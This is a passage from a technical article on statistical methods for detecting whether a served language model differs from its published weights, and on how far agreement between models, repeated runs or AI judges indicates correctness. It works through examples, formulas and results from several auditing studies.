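| 85% | about 680 |
| 89% | about 14,700 |

Most answers are longer than "approve" or "reject", so a test also needs a way to compare two sets of texts.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare texts by meaning. They mostly test changes to the prompt, but the same steps work for a change to the model:

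1. Sample k answers from the original system and k from the perturbed one.
2. Use a sentence encoder to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Compute the similarity of pairs of embeddings. One set of similarities, P₀, covers all pairs of original answers. The other, P₁, pairs each original answer with each perturbed one.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets are. This is the effect size.
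5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recompute the effect size each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

For step 4 they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two:

JSD = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M), where M = ½(P₀ + P₁)

It gives the same value in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

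### A permutation test on eight answers

Suppose the original model approves a claim in all four samples, while a noised copy approves it once and rejects it three times. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. All six pairs of original answers match, but only 4 of the 16 pairs of one original and one noised answer do. The effect size is 0.38 nats.

If the noise had no effect, the labels "original" and "copy" would be arbitrary, and each of the 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four would be equally likely. The splits fall into four types:

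| Rejections in the "original" group | Number of splits | Matches within the group | Matches across groups | Effect size (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 33% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 25% | 0.03 |

Five of the 70 splits have an effect size as large as the real one, so p = 5/70, or 0.071. The evaluator can't reject the null hypothesis, even though the approval rate fell from 100% to 25%. With eight answers from each model in the same proportions, the effect size is still 0.38, but p falls to 45/12,870, or 0.0035.

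Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the software tries B random ones:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an effect at least as large) / (1 + B)

The permutation test has to shuffle the answers, not the similarities. Each original answer in the example appears in seven pairs, so the similarities aren't independent. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) used an earlier version of the method that permuted in "similarity space", and the 2025 version changed this because of the dependence between similarities.

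The effect size can miss a large change in behaviour, however many samples are taken. If the original model approves a claim half the time and the copy always approves it, two answers from the original match half the time, and so do one answer from the original and one from the copy. P₀ and P₁ are then equal. Running the test again with the two models swapped would detect the change, because the copy's answers always match each other.

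### Dependence on the embedding

The test can detect only the differences that the encoder represents. Rauba and colleagues assume an encoder whose distances follow human judgements of similarity, and they acknowledge that a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no change in meaning with this encoder. When they tried several encoders, both the p-values and the effect sizes varied. Hoche and colleagues found that general-purpose encoders can miss contradictions, so a test that uses one may miss them too.

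In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues told nine older models to answer a healthcare question in one of eight roles. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the other four, such as a comedian or a child, to alter them. For GPT-4, two of the nonmedical roles had a significant effect, and none of the medical roles did.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret without a baseline, because small samples from the same distribution usually give a value above zero. GPT-4's effect size was 0.22 in the role of a doctor (not significant) and 0.32 in the role of a comedian (significant). Across all nine models, non-significant values reached 0.28, while one significant value was only 0.24.

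They also compared other models with GPT-4 and found a significant difference for only two. Separately trained models almost certainly don't have identical output distributions, so the other comparisons probably had too few samples or an encoder that missed the differences.

### Model Equality Testing

Companies that sell access to an open model may not run exactly the weights that its developer published. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a hypothesis test, and later methods for auditing model services usually measure themselves against theirs. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, let y and y′ be two answers from the reference model, z and z′ two answers from the service, and k a measure of similarity, called a kernel:

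MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

E stands for the average over random draws. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity across groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Because the MMD includes the similarity within the second group, it detects the change from half approvals to all approvals, where it equals 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

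Gao and colleagues found that a very simple kernel worked best. It counts the positions at which two texts have the same token:

k(y, z) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = zᵢ}

The Hamming kernel, named after the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts have the same word. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of four positions. "Then the cat sat" and "The cat sat down" match at none, because the extra word shifts the others along. The kernel therefore measures wording and position, not meaning. Unlike a test for identical texts, it counts partial matches, which is useful because long sampled answers are almost never identical and a small sample may contain no exact matches.

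Simulations of the Hamming test used 25 prompts that asked five open models to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With an average of ten samples per prompt, or 250 from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4% against rounded weights and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. The other four tests in the comparison had less power at this sample size. The Hamming test could also detect that a model had been trained further on computer code, even though all the prompts used Wikipedia text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, though many users wouldn't count that as a change.

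In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. They flagged 11 endpoints, and only flagged an endpoint if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published weights. The company Perplexity failed every test. Its answers seemed less varied than the reference model's. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

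Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights are unchanged. Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed using quantisation, which could alter the outputs. Only one other company disclosed optimisations that could do so. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

### Ranks, probabilities and near-ties

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sample one answer per prompt from the service and 100 from a local copy of the reference model. They score each answer by the average log-rank of its tokens, where a token has rank 1 if it was the reference model's first choice, rank 2 if its second, and so on. If the service's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local answers, with no ties, its percentile is 0.30. If both models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1,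 and a standard test can detect when they don't. The prompts come from real conversations and each appears only once, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

In the simulations, providers sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and each test's score was its power averaged over that range. A test that flagged altered models no more often than unaltered ones would score about 0.05. With 100 requests to the service per test, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 on 4-bit copies of three models, and MMD scored 0.21 to 0.63. On 8-bit copies, both tests scored between 0.04 and 0.16, so neither was reliable.

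The audit by Zhu and colleagues also exposed a weakness of the Hamming kernel. For Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, MMD with this kernel detected a difference in every trial, while the rank test detected one in only 18.8%. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, MMD detected a difference in 21.1% of trials.

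Probabilities carry much more information than sampled text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These fluctuate from run to run, so the method averages them over ten requests at each of two times and applies a permutation test to the difference. The benchmark has 290 altered copies of five models, including copies with Gaussian noise in the weights. These are the AUROCs for telling altered copies from the originals, and the cost of hourly tests for a year at GPT-4.1 prices:

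| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the method's clearer advantages over the algebra questions are its lower cost and not needing an answer key. Its main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned. Four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints showed signs of change at several providers, including nine on the 14 endpoints at Fireworks, though nobody outside the companies can easily confirm what changed.

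A method from 2026 achieves similar sensitivity with text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the top two tokens are almost exactly tied, and then sample the first token at a very low temperature. Once temperature is included, the earlier formula for the first of two tokens, with a logit gap of g, becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

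Suppose a perturbation raises g, the logit gap between two candidate tokens, from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, the first token's probability p rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to detect by sampling. At T = 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%. If g had started at 1, the first token would have had practically all the probability at T = 0.01 before and after the change. A low temperature therefore makes the test extremely sensitive on tied prompts but nearly useless on the rest.

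To find the ties, the method sends each random prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps the prompts whose first token varies. This worked for most of the 131 endpoints tested, and monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods. On a fully deterministic server, greedy decoding would never produce two different first tokens for the same prompt, so the search would need a small positive temperature. Batching also affects near-ties, so a busier server could conceivably look like a changed model.

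### Sharing the seed

All these tests average over sampling noise. *DiFR* (short for divergence from reference; Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that noise by giving both models the same seed. It relies on a common sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick, which draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this selects tokens with exactly the softmax probabilities, but each seed fixes the random numbers, so with the same seed the same logits always give the same token.

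In the earlier four-word example, "all", "the", "your" and "that" had logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. If the seed gives 0.3, 0.9, −0.4 and 1.1 at T = 1, the totals are 1.5, 1.8, −0.3 and 0.6, and both models should pick "the". The DiFR score for a token is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider actually returned:

score = (total of the reference model's token) − (total of the provider's token)

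A provider that returned "the" would score 0, one that returned "all" would score 0.3, and one that returned "that" would score 1.2. Rounding differences between computers can explain an occasional small gap but rarely a large one. The evaluator can score every token with one pass of the reference model over the provider's answer, without generating any text.

With correct settings, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then averaged the scores over batches of tokens to see how well they could separate faulty settings from correct ones. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

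| Fault | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Key-value cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Using the wrong seed doesn't change the distribution of answers, so neither MMD nor the rank test could detect it. DiFR tests the stricter hypothesis that the provider produced the tokens the specified seed should give.

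The weak result for temperature follows from the formula. When the random numbers stay the same, a temperature of 1.1 makes each of them count 10% more, so a changed token scores at most a tenth of the difference between two random draws. Scores that small are easy to confuse with rounding differences between types of GPU. When the provider and the evaluator used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, also detected it. But a provider can evade a cross-entropy test by rounding the weights and adjusting the temperature until the average looks right, whereas DiFR still detected this manipulation.

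The method needs no seed at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues used it this way in November 2025 to check five public services for Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and Silicon Flow were close to the number formats they advertised, and the other three were further from the reference. Two of those three put an older system prompt and chat format around the user's message, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score can therefore come from a different prompt rather than damaged weights. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

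### Access each method needs

| Method | What the tested system must return | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based perturbation analysis | Sampled text | Samples from the original system and a sentence encoder |
| Model Equality Testing | Sampled text | Samples from the reference model |
| Near-tied prompts | First tokens at low temperature | Earlier samples |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | Earlier records |
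| Rank-based test | One answer per prompt | Reference weights |
| DiFR | Text from a known seed and sampling method | Reference weights |

Anyone who adds noise to a model or flips its bits has both sets of weights and controls the seed, so they have little reason to use a weaker test based only on output text. They can compute the total variation distance (TV) at each position of a fixed text without sampling, and use a shared seed to find where the models choose different tokens. They still need sampled answers to estimate how often the finished answers differ in meaning.

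### Many prompts and many copies

An evaluator who tests 20 prompts separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the threshold by the number of tests. In their experiment with roles, 18 of the 72 combinations of model and role had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the effects are probably real. But the corrected threshold is 0.05/72, or 0.0007, and at most two of the 18 could meet it, both for the comedian role.

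Correcting for 72 tests means each test needs about 2.3 times as many answers to keep 80% power. A permutation test also needs at least 1,439 shuffles, because with fewer, its smallest possible p-value is above the corrected threshold.

The alternative is to combine all the prompts in one test, as Model Equality Testing and the rank test do. Small changes on many prompts then add up, but the result doesn't show which prompts changed, and the test may miss a large change on a single prompt. With a fixed set of prompts, the software should swap answers only within a prompt, because an answer about tax law isn't interchangeable with one about cooking.

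Even a thousand answers from one noised copy of a model test only a single draw of the weight noise. To estimate how often noise of that size changes the output, an evaluator has to test several independently noised copies and report the share that differ from the original model.

### Detectable changes and important ones

With enough samples, a test can detect a change too small for any user to notice. Suppose the original approves 90% of claims and the copy 89%, each measured on 20,000 independent answers. The p-value is about 0.001, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. If the evaluator decided beforehand to accept a change of up to 2 points, the copy passes, although the change is real. With only 100 answers from each model, the same 1-point difference is far from significant, but the interval runs from −7.5 to 9.5 points, so the copy might be much worse.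 The interval is more useful than the p-value in both cases.

MMD and DiFR scores have no natural unit, so it is harder to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring a deliberate, mild perturbation, such as an 8-bit key-value cache, and treating anything smaller as harmless. But in their own tests, one ordinary software package for running Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did. They excluded it from the acceptable configurations, though another evaluator could reasonably have included it. Gao and colleagues used the distances between different models as their scale, which let them compare Perplexity's version of Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

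Neither scale measures answer quality. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could check the answers automatically, differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). The MMD between two versions of a Llama model was large even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems. One version wrote incorrect code, and the other wrote "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks.

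## What agreement does and does not show about correctness

A statistical test can show that a perturbation changed a model's answers, but not whether the answers were right before or after. Comparing outputs does support one firm conclusion about correctness, which is that if two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose every question has exactly one right answer. Whenever two systems give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so together they must make at least as many errors as they have disagreements. If they disagree on a share D of the questions and have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

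e₁ + e₂ ≥ D, and therefore (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ D/2

If two systems disagree on 20% of questions, their average error rate is at least 10%. At least one of them must therefore have an error rate of 10% or more, but the disagreement rate doesn't show which one, and the other may make no errors.

If five repeated runs split 3 to 2 between two answers, at most three are right, and all five may be wrong. Over many questions, average accuracy can't exceed the average share of runs that give the most common answer.

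The true error of two models can be far above the minimum implied by their disagreement. Llama2-13b and its 4-bit copy differed on about 100 of every 1,000 exam questions, which implies an average error of at least 5%. According to the answer key, the actual average was about 46.5%.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this kind of logic in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* to build alarms that need only the total number of times each judge gave each verdict. In one example, GPT-4 and the MT-Bench dataset's authors separately judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, picking a winner or declaring a tie for each. GPT-4 picked the second answer 18 times and the authors picked it 10 times, so they must have disagreed on at least 8 pairs. At least one of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so they made at least 8 errors in total, and one of them made at least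 4. That judge was at most 84% accurate, so at least one judge fails if an evaluator requires 90% accuracy from both.

The bound does not hold if a question has several acceptable answers. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that human judges agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. So either the judges' average error is at least 10%, or some comparisons have no single right verdict.

The bound can also be false if the test of sameness is faulty, for example if it counts "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. An evaluator can correct for this by reading a sample of the disagreements. If both answers are acceptable in a quarter of them, a disagreement rate of 20% falls to 15%, and the minimum average error falls to 7.5%. The opposite fault, treating different answers as the same, weakens the bound but does not make it false.

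### Perfect stability at any accuracy

Agreement does not guarantee correctness. A model that returns "B" to every prompt has an agreement rate of 1 and an entropy of zero, but it scores only 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, and almost zero on open questions.

Reordering the options would expose this model, but not one that has a plausible wrong answer for each question and gives it every time. If the outputs agree on every question, they could all be right under one possible answer key and all wrong under another, so complete agreement doesn't rule out any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

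Agreement is useful evidence of correctness if a model's answers tend to agree more when they are right. Checking whether they do requires an answer key.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course drew from three GPT-4.1 models, which are now old. They drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between the top share and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve settings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering.

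If the top share were a calibrated probability, answers with a share of at least 0.8 would be wrong at most 20% of the time. On GPQA they were wrong much more often:

| Model | Results with a top share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model agreed with itself most but was no more accurate than mini. The participants didn't record which versions of the models they used, so Ding reran 48 questions on known versions. Both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 again had the higher average top share (0.89 versus 0.82). In a small check on newer models, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The answer key may be wrong for a few GPQA questions, which would inflate all these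 figures.

Ding also used agreement to decide when to stop sampling, which doesn't require assuming that the agreed answer is correct. Stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus cut the number of samples by 60% without making the majority answer wrong more often.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial exam questions, each altered in up to ten ways, such as by paraphrasing or translation. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 and called an answer consistent if it scored at least 0.8.

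| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But 90% of the answers were consistent, and they accounted for 60% of the errors, so an evaluator who reviewed only the inconsistent answers would have missed most of the errors.

A stricter threshold would hardly help, because 77.7% of the consistent errors were the same wrong answer in every version. Requiring perfect consistency only reduced consistent errors from 5.24% of all observations to 5.05%. (The 23,170 observations reuse the same 800 questions many times, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.)

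*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors where 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer all meant the same thing. On older models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers, so it predictably did worse on the consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others.

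More worryingly, methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to spot errors from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. On science questions, its AUROC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for consistent ones.

Written reasoning may make a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often, while reducing how many there are. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and measured pairwise agreement among the wrong answers. Reasoning raised this agreement in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of maths problems. It also cut the share of problems on which the model was usually wrong from an average of 37% to 14%.

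Stability is not a safe way to choose between models either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models reproduced known clinical mistakes more often than less consistent models with similar benchmark scores. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict these mistakes.

### Errors that models share

A perturbed copy is a poor check on the original model because it repeats most of the original's errors. Llama2-13b and its 4-bit copy agreed on roughly 900 of every 1,000 answers, and 398 of those shared answers were wrong. Agreement raised the chance that an answer was right only from 53.5% to 55.8%.

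A different model is a better check if it makes different errors. The table takes two models that are each right 70% of the time and varies how much their errors overlap:

| Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 9% | 33% | 94% |
| 49% | 9% | 80% | 87% |
| 60% | 20% | 80% | 79% |
| 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

In the first row, the models make errors independently and, when wrong, choose at random among three wrong options. In the last row, the models are identical, so their agreement adds no evidence that an answer is correct.

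Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. One pair from different developers, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

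Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding used a stricter baseline that preserved each model's preferences among the option letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected under this baseline.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper's explanation is shared errors, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally could score lower than the strongest model even without them.

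Tan and colleagues found less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Their questions were open-ended, which allows far more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test, and they counted an error as shared only if both models made it consistently. Overlap also depends on which models are compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often both answers in a pair were wrong in the same way, counting only pairs with at least one wrong answer. The share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models.

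### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With extra assumptions, agreement can yield an estimate of accuracy. One common assumption is that models make their errors independently. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, developed a general method for questions with two possible answers. The simplest case has three models, each equally accurate on both answers. If models i and j have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

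aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

This rearranges to 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). Three models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of questions, then every model has the same accuracy p, where (2p − 1)² = 0.36, so p is either 0.8 or 0.2. To rule out 0.2, the evaluator also has to assume that the models are better than chance.

Shared errors can make this method badly overestimate accuracy. Suppose all three models give the same wrong answer to 20% of the questions and are independently right 80% of the time on the rest. Each pair then agrees on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 74.4% of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but the true accuracy is 64%. If the models had all been right on that 20% instead, their accuracy would have been 84%, but they would have agreed exactly as often, so an evaluator can't tell from the outputs which case applies.

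Language models share training data and methods, so it is hard to defend the assumption that their errors are independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops this assumption and, as a result, can only narrow accuracy to a range. The assumption is no easier to defend for repeated runs of one model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated judgements of the same item were strongly correlated, which made estimates that assume independence biased and overconfident.

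*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) uses a different assumption to compare networks trained by the same procedure with different random choices. It assumes that the group is calibrated, so an answer chosen by 90% of the networks is right 90% of the time. If the networks split 90% to 10% on a two-option question, two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A random network gives the majority answer and is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or gives the minority answer and is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.9, which also totals 18%. The error rate therefore equals the disagreement rate, whereas disagreement alone proves only that the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate.

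If a model were calibrated, its unanimous answers would always be right, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4.1 had an average top share of 0.89 on GPQA, so two random samples would disagree on at most about 21% of questions, yet its most common answer was wrong on 52%. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that the size of the calibration error limits how far the disagreement rate can be from the true error rate, but measuring calibration error requires labels.

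These methods can work when their assumptions roughly hold. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined agreement with logical rules (for example, an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories). On four datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy, though they needed labels to check this.

### Models as judges

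Evaluators often use another model as a judge in place of an answer key. The simplest kind of judge answers the question itself and marks any matching answer as correct. If that judge is right 80% of the time, a perfect model would score only 80%, while a weaker model would get credit for every error it shared with the judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

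A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. With a correlation of ρ = 0.206, these were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but with ρ at 0.56, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which could explain some of these shared errors, but the correlation among the leading models barely changed on the same dataset.

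The effective number measures how precise the panel's average vote is, not how often the majority is right. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, while that of a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, even though the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

*Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) proposes a test for rejecting an unsuitable judge. The test adds increasing amounts of noise to the input, measures the judge's performance five times at each level, and fits a straight line to the results. The judge fails unless its performance declines significantly, because a judge that relies on the input should do worse as the input gets worse. The noise consists of typing errors and missing words for text, and Gaussian noise for tables of numbers.

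GPT-5 mini passed on all four text datasets but on only 49 of 138 tabular classification tasks and 5 of 21 tabular regression tasks. Of those 49 passes, 17 came from only one of the two types of Gaussian noise, and chance could account for many of them. A failure may also mean that the noise affected columns that didn't matter.

The protocol needs an answer key because it compares the judge's outputs with the true labels at every noise level. Someone with those labels can measure the judge's accuracy directly. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the noise test also reveals judges that rely on weak cues, but their evidence is thin. Median accuracy on clean data was 69.1% for tasks where the judge passed the test and 61.8% where it failed, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.6 to 18.6 percentage points.

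Without labels, an evaluator can still check whether the judge's verdicts change when noise makes the text unreadable. If they don't, the judge can't be basing them on the text.

### What a small labelled sample adds

Suppose two models answer 10,000 questions and agree on 9,000. Without labels, the evaluator knows only that their average error is at least 5%. An expert then grades a random sample of 180 agreed answers and 20 disagreements:

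| Group | Share of questions | Graded | First model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 90% | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Disagree | 10% | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The first model's estimated error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 45% = 13.5%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 18%. Two-thirds of that error comes from questions on which the models agreed. In the sample, the error rate among agreed answers is 10%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 15%. Comparing outputs alone could not have produced this estimate.

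Grading only the disagreements is enough to find out which model is more accurate, as with the compressed copies. To estimate how accurate either model is, the expert has to grade mostly agreed answers. Grading 100 answers from each group instead would widen the 95% interval from about ±4.5 to ±5.4 points for the same total number of labels.

Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of check before relying on consistency in a new field. The labels have to come from that field, because even within finance the share of errors that were consistent ranged from 48% on the first level of a professional analysts' exam to 83% on calculations from financial tables.
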